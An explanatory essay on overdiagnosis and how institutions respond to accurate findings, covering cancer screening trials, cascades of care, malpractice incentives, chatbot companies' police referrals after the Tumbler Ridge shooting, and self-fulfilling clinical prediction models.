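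Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because diagnoses fell by only a third between 2013 and 2018 while the death rate among patients more than tripled. The mix of cancers was also no more advanced in 2018, when 52.8% had spread beyond the thyroid, compared with 55.5% in 2013. The point about follow-up is stronger. When Kim and colleagues counted only deaths in the first year after diagnosis, patients from 2015 to 2018 did about as badly as those from 2005 to 2011, and only patients diagnosed around the peak did better. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the peak included many harmless cancers. But thyroid cancer can take many years to kill, so data that stop in 2018 or 2019 could miss some of the harm from diagnosing less.

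### Heart monitors and stroke

The same pattern can occur outside cancer. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke by letting clots form in the heart. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. In the LOOP study, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, Jesper Svendsen and colleagues tested whether looking harder for atrial fibrillation would prevent strokes.

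Researchers recruited 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but at least one other risk factor for stroke. They randomly assigned 1,501 to have a small heart monitor implanted under the skin and 4,503 to usual care. When a monitor recorded an episode of six minutes or more, doctors recommended anticoagulants. The table gives the results after a median of about five years. The hazard ratio is the rate of each event in the monitor group divided by the rate under usual care.

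| | Monitor | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.59) |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% | 2.72 (2.41 to 3.08) |
| Stroke or clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.26 (0.95 to 1.69) |

For every 100 people with a monitor, about 20 more learned that they had atrial fibrillation and about 17 more started anticoagulants. About one fewer had a stroke and about one more had a major bleed, and chance could explain either difference. The result is compatible with anything from 39% fewer strokes to 5% more, so the trial does not prove that the monitors were useless. Svendsen and colleagues suggested that some atrial fibrillation may not be worth screening for. Continuous monitoring picks up brief episodes, which may be less dangerous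 than the longer ones that doctors usually find. Even if a monitor correctly detects a six-minute episode, the patient may not need an anticoagulant.

### Estimating overdiagnosis from excess cases

To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers compare groups. At the end of a randomised screening trial, the screened group will normally have more diagnosed cancers, because screening brings some diagnoses forward. If all of those cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the control group will catch up in later years. If it has had enough time and the two groups still differ, the remaining excess is overdiagnosis:

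overdiagnosed cancers = extra cancers when screening ends − cancers by which the control group later catches up

Welch and Black apply this to a mammography trial in the Swedish city of Malmö. After ten years, doctors had diagnosed 741 breast cancers in the screened group and 591 in the control group, a difference of 150. Over the next 15 years, further diagnoses in the control group narrowed the difference by 35, to 115.

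They do the same for a trial at the Mayo Clinic, which screened people for lung cancer with chest X-rays and tests of coughed-up mucus. After six years there were 143 lung cancers in the screened group and 87 in the control group, a gap of 56. The gap narrowed by 10 over the next five years and did not narrow further in the 16 years after that. The remaining 46 were about half of the 90 cancers that screening had detected, a much higher share than the uncertain estimate of 7% for CT screening.

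### Why estimates for breast screening vary so much

Wang and colleagues report that estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%. Part of the reason is that researchers divide by different numbers. The Malmö trial alone can yield anything from 10% to 31%:

| Excess | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150, with no allowance for catching up | 477 cancers that screening found | 31% |
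| 115 | 477 cancers that screening found | 24% |
| 115 | All 741 cancers in the screened group during the trial | 16% |
| Excess over the trial and the next 15 years | All cancers expected in that time without screening | 10% |

In 2006, Sophia Zackrisson and colleagues published the 10% figure from their Malmö follow-up. Welch and Black prefer 24%, because only a cancer found by screening can be overdiagnosed. A woman whose mammogram has just revealed a cancer would want to know the 24% figure. The 10% figure is more useful to a health service estimating how much screening adds to the total number of breast cancers.

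Estimates of overdiagnosis also depend on the length of follow-up. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* describes how a single screen might catch 86% of the cancers that would otherwise be diagnosed in the following year, 26% of those in the fifth year and 11% of those in the eighth. On these figures, if the underlying rate of cancer is steady, more than a third of the cancers brought forward from the next nine years would still look like an excess after three years. A study that stopped then would report substantial overdiagnosis even if there were none.

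Study design can also lower an estimate. If many people in the control group get screened anyway, the two groups look more alike. In an American trial of prostate screening where this happened, the screened group had 22% more prostate cancers than the controls. The difference was 70% in the European trial, where probably fewer controls were screened, but which also used a lower threshold for biopsy. Estimates for prostate screening vary even more than those for breast screening, from 25% to 80%, according to ecancer's *Study methods influence estimates of lead time and overdiagnosis in prostate cancer*.

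The highest estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis tend to come from studies without a randomised control group. In 2009 Karsten Jørgensen and Peter Gøtzsche compared breast cancer rates before and after organised screening began in five countries or regions, and estimated overdiagnosis at 52%. Researchers using this method have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening. If breast cancer was becoming more common for other reasons and they allowed too little for this, they would count part of the increase as overdiagnosis. Researchers also differ over whether to include ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts.

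### How far randomised trials answer the critics

Critics of high estimates can therefore fairly say that some of these estimates count early detection as excess. This objection has little force against the Mayo trial, because the control group stopped catching up after five years and researchers watched for another 16. Most of the Malmö excess also persisted for 15 years. But by 2010 only one of the nine randomised mammography trials had reported such long-term follow-up, and the margin of error around the 10% figure just included zero. Both trials used older technology, and a modern scanner could produce a larger or smaller excess. The trials are good evidence that screening can cause overdiagnosis, but weaker evidence of how much any current programme causes.

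Critics also point out that nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Welch and Black agree, except when a person is never treated and dies of something else. Neuroblastoma is another partial exception. When Japanese doctors offered to watch small tumours instead of treating them, 11 of 17 couples accepted, and the tumour regressed in all 11 infants. For most cancers, though, a doctor who tells a patient to ignore the diagnosis risks leaving a harmful cancer untreated.

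Uncertainty about which cases are harmless is a good reason for caution with a patient who already has a diagnosis, but a much weaker reason to offer the test to healthy people, because that decision can be based on results for the whole group. A government could see that screening babies for neuroblastoma was not reducing deaths without knowing which babies had harmless tumours.

The decision is harder for breast screening because there is a benefit to weigh against the harm. Welch and Black calculate that in the Malmö trial there were 62 fewer breast cancer deaths in the screened group and 115 overdiagnosed women, or about one death avoided for every two women overdiagnosed. Other researchers put the ratio at one to ten. Many women would accept the first ratio, but some would refuse the second. Welch and Black think people in the same situation could reasonably choose differently, and suggest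 giving each woman a one-page balance sheet. In their draft, of 1,000 women who have a mammogram every year from age 50 to 60, one avoids dying of breast cancer, between 2 and 10 have treatment they did not need, and between 200 and 500 have at least one false alarm.

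## The view that the response is at fault, not the finding

A healthy person can decline a screening test, but many findings come from scans that doctors ordered for a good reason, such as a CT scan after a car crash. Screening fewer people would not prevent these findings, so some doctors would keep the information and change how they respond to it. On this view, finding the nodules in Casarella's lungs was reasonable, but the surgeons should have waited and scanned again instead of operating.

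If this view is right, patients could have the benefits of better detection without most of the harm. But its defenders need to explain why trained people so often choose the worse response, and show that something can get them to choose a better one.

### Incidentalomas and cascades

In a 1982 paper on how to manage them, Glenn Geelhoed and Edward Druy used the word "incidentaloma" for masses that CT scans had begun to reveal in the adrenal glands, which make hormones. Doctors now use the word for masses in many organs. Most adrenal incidentalomas are harmless, but a few are cancers or release too much hormone. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* notes that European guidelines for adrenal masses base the next step on size, appearance on the scan and hormone production, so finding a mass need not lead to surgery.

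Four years later James Mold and Howard Stein described the "cascade effect" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They chose the word to suggest a sequence of events that nobody can stop once it begins. Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, gives the example of Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old who goes for a yearly check-up. His doctor hears a faint, probably harmless heart murmur and orders an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, so a cardiologist sends him to hospital, where doctors thread a catheter into his heart and find that the pressure is normal.

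Rodrigo's cascade included an error, since the ultrasound suggested a disease he did not have. But the murmur that prompted the first step was real. Many cascades mix accurate findings with false positives, so studies of cascades do not measure the harm from accurate findings alone.

Ganguli, a physician at Harvard, points out that each step in a cascade looks like a rational response to the one before. The cascade as a whole can still be harmful. Suppose that 1,000 people have a faint heart murmur, and 2 of them have a serious disease that treatment would cure. A harmless ultrasound scan looks abnormal in 100 of the 1,000, including the 2 with the disease. All 100 then have a catheter test, which finds both sick patients and seriously injures 3 people.

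The first doctor reasons that an ultrasound is painless and might save a life. The cardiologist sees a patient with a 2% chance of serious disease and does not want to miss it. Together they help 2 people and injure 3. The first doctor has not accounted for the catheter tests that the ultrasound will lead to. The cardiologist could decline to do those tests, but there is no reason to order an ultrasound if nobody will act on an abnormal result.

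### How often cascades happen

For *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli and colleagues invited 991 internists (specialists in adult medicine) to complete a questionnaire and analysed the 376 eligible responses. Of these doctors, 99.4% had seen a cascade after an incidental finding, and 94.4% had seen one that uncovered nothing both important and treatable. 68.4% reported that cascades had caused their patients psychological harm, 57.5% a financial burden, 15.6% physical harm and 0.2% a death.

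The survey also found that 90.9% of the doctors had seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable, and 59.0% had seen one uncover a cancer. In a commentary quoted in MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma*, John Mandrola and Daniel Morgan emphasised that nearly as many physicians report good outcomes, and that following up a vague abnormality on a heart tracing sometimes reveals a dangerous narrowing of the main artery that supplies the heart.

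This is a fair reply to the claim that cascades are always useless, but the two percentages don't measure how often each kind occurs. A doctor who has seen one useful cascade and fifty useless ones counts once in each figure. When asked about frequency, 31.1% of doctors said they saw useless cascades at least monthly, and 14.8% said the same of useful ones. These answers also rely on memory, and doctors may remember a cancer better than a normal scan.

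Doctors also described their most recent cascade, and about a third thought the test that started it may not have been appropriate. The rest did not say this, which suggests that many cascades would still happen if doctors avoided unnecessary tests. Doctors reported some harm to the patient or to themselves in 81.8% of the cascades that found something important, compared with 86.5% of those that did not. Harm to doctors included wasted time and frustration, so these figures are a poor guide to how often injuries occurred.

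Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, used insurance records, which do not depend on memory, to study Americans aged 66 or over who had cataract surgery and no known heart disease. Good evidence shows that routine tests before this low-risk operation do not make it safer. The researchers compared 12,408 patients who had an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) before surgery with 97,775 who did not, and counted heart tests, treatments, specialist visits and hospital stays over the next 90 days.

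Of those who had the recording, 15.9% had at least one event that might have been part of a cascade. Many of these events would have happened anyway, since patients without the recording had heart tests too. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the researchers attributed 5 to 11 events per 100 patients to the recording. The lower figure leaves out heart tests done before the cataract operation, because those tests may also have been routine preparation.

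By the higher estimate, 100 recordings led to about 8 extra tests and 0.3 extra treatments, or roughly 24 tests for each treatment. The extra care cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, an estimated $35 million a year, about ten times the cost of the recordings. The records do not show whether the treatments helped. The cause of the extra care is also somewhat uncertain. Total spending differed between the groups by $1,707 per patient, three times the amount the researchers could trace to cascade events, and some of that gap may reflect differences in health that the adjustment missed.

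The emergency-department study found the opposite problem. At one hospital in southern Italy, 35,081 visits in 2023 led to the discovery of 53 possible tumours, about 1.5 per 1,000 visits. Most of these patients went home without a follow-up plan, so the likelier failure was too little care. The researchers estimated that 15–20% of the tumours, or 8 to 11 patients, might be overdiagnosed, but they based this on guideline thresholds and did not follow the patients to see what happened. They also counted tumours that may have caused the patient's symptoms, which would not be incidental findings. A clear rule for each kind of finding could help at this hospital too, by making sure that a patient with a dangerous tumour comes back.

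### Why institutions do too much

A needless biopsy is less likely to lead to a complaint than a missed cancer, which has an identifiable victim and a dated scan showing what the doctor should have noticed. The American College of Cardiology's *Incidental Findings in Cardiac Imaging* (2025) describes a malpractice claim by the estate of a patient whose heart scan had shown suspicious lung nodules. Nobody followed them up, and the claim alleged that the resulting two-year delay in diagnosis led to the patient's death. A patient whose needless biopsy is benign may instead feel relieved and regard the doctor as thorough.

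This difference can change decisions even if doctors estimate every risk correctly. Suppose that leaving a dangerous nodule alone does 100 points of harm that a biopsy would prevent, and that a needless biopsy does 5 points. If *p* is the chance that the nodule is dangerous, a biopsy does more good than harm when

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 4.8%. But suppose the doctor gets the full blame for a missed cancer and only a tenth of the blame for the harm from needless biopsies. The 5 becomes 0.5, and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. This doctor would order a biopsy for a nodule with a 1% chance of being dangerous, although patients with such nodules would on average be better off without one.

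Of the doctors in the national survey who had pursued their most recent incidental finding, 30.8% gave fear of a lawsuit as a reason. About a fifth of all the doctors surveyed had ever faced a malpractice suit, and only 11.4% of that fifth had faced one over a missed incidental finding. Still, fear of lawsuits seems to affect care. *Stopping the Flood* (Chandrashekar, Fendrick and Ganguli, 2021) cites research on the American military health system, where some patients cannot sue. The possibility of a lawsuit led to more intensive care but no better outcomes.

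Once a cascade has begun, doctors often have no rule for when to end it. In the survey, 53.2% knew of no guideline for their most recent case. *Why Do Physicians Pursue Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings?* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2020) presented the same doctors with written cases. According to MDLinx, 62.4% would have ordered more tests without evidence to guide them. Another test rarely brings the risk to zero and can produce an incidental finding of its own, so a doctor who wants to be certain can almost always find a reason to continue.

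Guidelines do not always reduce testing. Ganguli and colleagues warn that some guidelines lead radiologists to recommend follow-up, and other doctors to order it, more often than they otherwise would. To shorten a cascade of tests, a guideline has to specify when doctors can stop, because listing only reasons for another scan makes the cascade longer.

Payment may also encourage extra tests. Under fee-for-service insurance, hospitals and doctors earn money from each one, and the $35 million that Medicare spent on cascades after cataract electrocardiograms went to those who provided the care. In that study, cascades were slightly more common in areas with more cardiologists, and more common when a heart specialist had recorded the electrocardiogram. Both results fit the payment explanation, but specialists may also see sicker patients or take abnormal tracings more seriously.

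The doctors did not think money was the main problem. Only 16.2% believed that paying for results instead of activity would help, while 42.0% chose malpractice reform. Doctors may not notice how payment affects their decisions, or may not want to admit it. Trainees were more willing than senior doctors to cite payment (23.9% against 9.4%). Still, the evidence that payment causes cascades is weaker than the evidence that blame does.

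Patients also expect a response. In the United States, a law that took effect in 2021 gives them immediate electronic access to their results, so a patient may read about a nodule before the doctor has had a chance to explain it. Mandrola and Morgan add that the public hears constantly about the dangers of individual diseases and hardly at all about overdiagnosis. The survey does not suggest that requests from patients are a leading cause, however:

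| Reason for following up the most recent finding | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| It seemed clinically important | 59.1% |
| Practice or community norms | 43.7% |
| Concern about a lawsuit | 30.8% |
| The patient asked | 20.1% |
| Another doctor advised it | 19.5% |

Doctors could give more than one reason. The most common, given by most of these doctors, was that they believed the finding mattered, which fits poorly with the view that incentives are to blame. Changing the law or the payment system would not correct a mistaken belief about the risk, though better evidence about which findings are dangerous might.

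### When a chatbot company calls the police

AI companies face a similar imbalance of blame when their systems flag users who write about violence. A flag can be accurate, because the user did describe killing someone, without showing whether the user will do it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people also discuss violence in fiction, in history and politics, and when they are frightened or angry. The company must then choose between ignoring the conversation, closing the account and telling the police.

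In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already used software to pass conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. In June 2025 the software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The account contained scenarios of gun violence and some employees were concerned, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the Lethbridge Herald (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning.

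On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The flag was correct, but the response did not prevent the attack. Nobody can know whether a police visit eight months earlier would have. OpenAI had a reason for its high threshold. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports the company's concern that officers can cause distress by turning up at someone's home. A threshold low enough to catch this user might also have sent police to many people who would never have hurt anyone.

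After the shooting, critics blamed OpenAI's decision not to alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for that decision, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general also complained that the company would not hand over the chat history.

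OpenAI's criteria are now looser. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of its detection software's thresholds.

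Public anger probably did not cause all of this. By O'Leary's account, OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with mental health and law enforcement experts several months before the letter, and so probably before the shooting. But the letter also describes ministers insisting that no community should have to face such a tragedy. That demand pushes a company towards more referrals without indicating how many would be too many.

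OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said these were helping to disrupt violent plots, but did not say how many led to an arrest, how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Other companies make referrals too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

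In at least one case, a referral probably protected someone. A 25-year-old man in Florida had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police found that he had also been sending her threats and harassing messages. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. The police did not have to rely on the chats alone, because they could check them against the messages and speak to the woman.

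A Brazilian case is harder to judge. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case also lacked the replies. An accurate record of the user's messages can mislead if the replies would have shown that the user was, for example, writing a story.

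A needless police visit can lead to death as well as distress. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore during a wellness check, a visit to make sure that a person is safe. Her case did not involve a chatbot, and one death does not show how often such visits end badly, but it does mean that a company cannot assume a referral poses no risk to the person it reports.

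Referrals may also affect people who are never reported. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Florida case, argues that users who fear monitoring may hide violent thoughts, making people who need help harder to find. It compares this to the dilemma of American therapists, who owe their patients confidentiality but may have to warn someone a patient threatens. The effect is plausible, but the commentary gives no measurements of it.

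OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country. To estimate the net effect of referrals, outsiders would need to know how many led police to people who posed no danger, and what happened to those people. A company has little reason to collect those figures if it publishes only its successes and is sued only for failing to act.

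### Whether better responses work

Some doctors who want to improve the response doubt that it will be easy. Chandrashekar and colleagues agree with critics of overdiagnosis that it is easier to avoid discovering an incidentaloma than to ignore one. They recommend both doing fewer unnecessary tests and managing the findings better.

One possible remedy is to tell doctors how common a finding is. Many healthy people have worn discs in their backs, and a doctor who knows this might be less inclined to order more tests. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial at several American health systems by adding to spine scan reports a note on how often people of the patient's age have the same abnormalities without pain. The note did not reduce the amount of spine care patients went on to have. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that it failed because it described the population instead of the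 individual patient and did not recommend what to do.

According to the same commentary, changes to malpractice law have also done little so far to reduce unnecessary care. The commentary proposes "safe harbour" laws, which would protect a doctor who followed a guideline based on good evidence. Such a law would directly address the imbalance of blame, since a doctor who left a 5 mm nodule alone could cite the guideline. However, this would work only if the guideline permitted doctors to take no further action.

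Size thresholds are rules about which findings to act on. In 2015 Paul Pinsky and colleagues reanalysed the National Lung Screening Trial using Lung-RADS, a newer set of American rules that raised the usual threshold for a positive first scan from 4 mm to 6 mm. Among people without lung cancer, the share with a positive first scan fell from 26.6% to 12.8%. The share of cancers the first scan caught also fell, from 93.5% to 84.9%. Some of the missed cancers would have been found at the next yearly scan, perhaps in time to treat. The reanalysis counted positive results, so it does not show how many biopsies or operations the new threshold would have prevented.

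In the NELSON trial, doctors repeated the scan after a few months if a nodule's volume was borderline. Only about 2% of scans led to a referral for suspected cancer, whereas 24% of CT scans in the American trial were positive. The comparison is not exact, because most positive results in the American trial led only to more imaging. NELSON also reduced lung cancer deaths, so repeating the scan before referring borderline cases does not seem to have deprived patients of the benefit of screening.

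For thyroid nodules, the evidence on thresholds again comes mostly from applying rules to old scans. In 2018 William Middleton and colleagues compared several guidelines on 3,422 nodules whose diagnosis they already knew. The American College of Radiology's rules, which set higher size thresholds for many nodules, would have led to biopsies of 47% of the benign nodules and 68% of the cancers. The American Thyroid Association's rules would have led to biopsies of 78% of the benign nodules and 76% of the cancers. Biopsying fewer cancers would be a serious drawback for most diseases, but many small thyroid cancers are harmless, so some of the patients whose cancers were left out might have been better off without a diagnosis.

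A doctor can also wait after diagnosing cancer. Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, began offering active surveillance in 1993 to patients with papillary thyroid cancers of 1 cm or less and no sign of spread. These patients have regular ultrasound scans and need surgery only if the cancer progresses. In 2016 Hitomi Oda and colleagues at the hospital compared 1,179 patients who chose surveillance with 974 who chose immediate surgery:

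| | Surveillance | Immediate surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Had surgery | 8.0% | 100% |
| Temporary vocal cord paralysis | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Permanent hypoparathyroidism | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| Died of thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 |

Of the 94 patients who switched from surveillance to surgery, 27 did so because the tumour had grown and 6 because cancer had appeared in the lymph nodes. The remaining 61 had other reasons, so even at a hospital that specialised in surveillance, most of the later operations were not a response to the disease getting worse.

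This study is the best evidence that changing the response can keep a finding from doing harm. All the patients knew they had cancer, and more than nine in ten of those under surveillance avoided an operation during the study. The evidence is limited because the patients chose their own treatment, the typical follow-up was only about four years, and the doctors were unusually experienced with surveillance. Surveillance may also go unused even where it is available, as the high rate of thyroid surgery in South Korea shows.

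Surveillance suits small thyroid cancers because they usually grow slowly, so doctors can check again before much has changed. It would be dangerous with a fast-growing cancer. A chatbot company often cannot check again, which makes surveillance harder. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, it could no longer see what the user was writing there. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

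## The view that an accurate prediction does not show what to do

To respond well to a finding, a doctor or official needs to know what each possible response would achieve. Many AI systems instead forecast an outcome, such as death within six months or dropping out of school, and leave people to infer what to do about it. Some statisticians and philosophers think much of the harm begins with this inference. A forecast can be right about what will probably happen without showing what would happen if people decided differently.

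### A model that harms patients and still scores well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who will live longest, for whom the side effects seem most worthwhile. Researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But the treatment was helping them, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow ones do. The hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who do not benefit from it.

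An invented example shows how bad this could be. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive that long with radiotherapy but only 20% without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Patients treated | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | All survivors | Model's AUC |
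|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Patients whom the model expects to survive | 500 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0.71 |
| Patients with fast tumours | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.60 |
| No one | 0 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0.71 |

The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will survive from those who will not. The AUC is the chance that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Under the old policy, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow tumours and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC is (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60. Under the new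 policy, the figures are 300 of 400 and 400 of 600, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71.

So 100 more patients die and the model appears to have improved. No more patients would have died if the hospital had given nobody radiotherapy. Treating only the patients with fast tumours would have halved the number of people with side effects without losing anyone, but the model's score would not have risen.

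### When good scores hide harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions. Their set-up has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups. Before doctors have the model, they treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above some threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if either group then does worse than before.

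The model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if the treatment makes it less likely in both. The new policy causes harm when it withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. A model that predicts survival is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful if doctors use it to withdraw a beneficial treatment from patients with a poor outlook.

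Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC can rise only if the gap between the groups widens. Either the group with the better outlook has done even better, or the group with the worse outlook has done even worse. Someone who knows the old policy can work out which:

| The model predicts | New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome | Treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
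| A good outcome | Treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many preventive drugs. Suppose that 20% of a high-risk group and 10% of a low-risk group would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk. Now 10% of each group has a heart attack, and the AUC falls to 0.5. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might scrap a model that had helped doctors prevent half of the heart attacks in the high-risk group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

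Testing a model on old data does not protect against harm, because neither result depends on how accurate the model was before doctors used it. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme assumptions, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

It is less clear how often this happens in real hospitals. The paper uses no patient data. Its closest real example is the Manchester score, which is meant to stop doctors over-treating people with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook. The paper does not show that the score has harmed anyone. Its proofs also assume that doctors previously treated all patients alike, which is often untrue.

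### What calibration can reveal

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the radiotherapy hospital, where the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival but only 20% survived once the radiotherapy stopped.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on old data can stay calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or it makes no difference to the outcome. The reason is that for any group

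change in survival = (new share treated − old share treated) × effect of treatment on survival

For patients with fast tumours, the change is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. The old forecast remains correct only if the change is zero, which requires one of the two factors to be zero. The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong, because the proof considers only the outcome that the model predicts. Under the other policy, acting on the forecasts caused 100 deaths. Suppose the hospital had instead used the same forecasts to give radiotherapy only to the patients most likely to die. It would have stopped treating slow tumours, on which radiotherapy had no effect. The model would have stayed calibrated, nobody would have died sooner, and 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

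### Retraining until the forecasts come true

When a model loses calibration, developers often retrain it on newer data. At the radiotherapy hospital, the retrained model would give patients with fast tumours a 20% chance of survival. This forecast is now correct, but it makes them look even less suitable for radiotherapy. The policy and the death rate stay the same. Further retraining changes nothing, because the forecasts already match the outcomes.

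Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for a measure of prediction error. Each round of retraining picks the model with the smallest average error on the data that the previous model helped to create:

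θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a family of standard learning algorithms achieves stability no matter how people respond to the predictions.

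Stability is useful to a developer, but it does not mean that people do well. One of the examples in the 2020 paper is a bank that charges customers more interest if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that type A customers would default 70% of the time if the bank treated everybody alike, and that the bank's predictions change this as follows:

true default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 50%)

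When the bank predicts a 70% default rate for type A customers, the true rate becomes 74%. The bank retrains the model, which then predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the model is stable and perfectly calibrated. Type A customers now default more often than they would have without the model. If type B customers start at 30% and respond in the same way, their rate falls to 25%, so they gain as much as type A customers lose.

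Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest possible error once its own effects are included. This model is even worse for type A customers than the stable one. It predicts a default rate of 83% and raises the true rate to about 77%. Its predictions are too high, but its average squared error is smaller than the stable model's because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. Both definitions are based on prediction error and leave out the effect of a default on the customer.

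Retraining can also mislead the people who check a model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case it considers, the sample matches the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a case in which the only forecast that could come true would be harmful. A study in Pittsburgh in the 1990s found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of death than other pneumonia patients, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had then used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home, and more of them would have died. A forecast of high risk would also prove wrong, because it would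 lead to intensive care and a good recovery. Only a forecast of middling risk would be accurate, because it would lead to middling care and middling outcomes.

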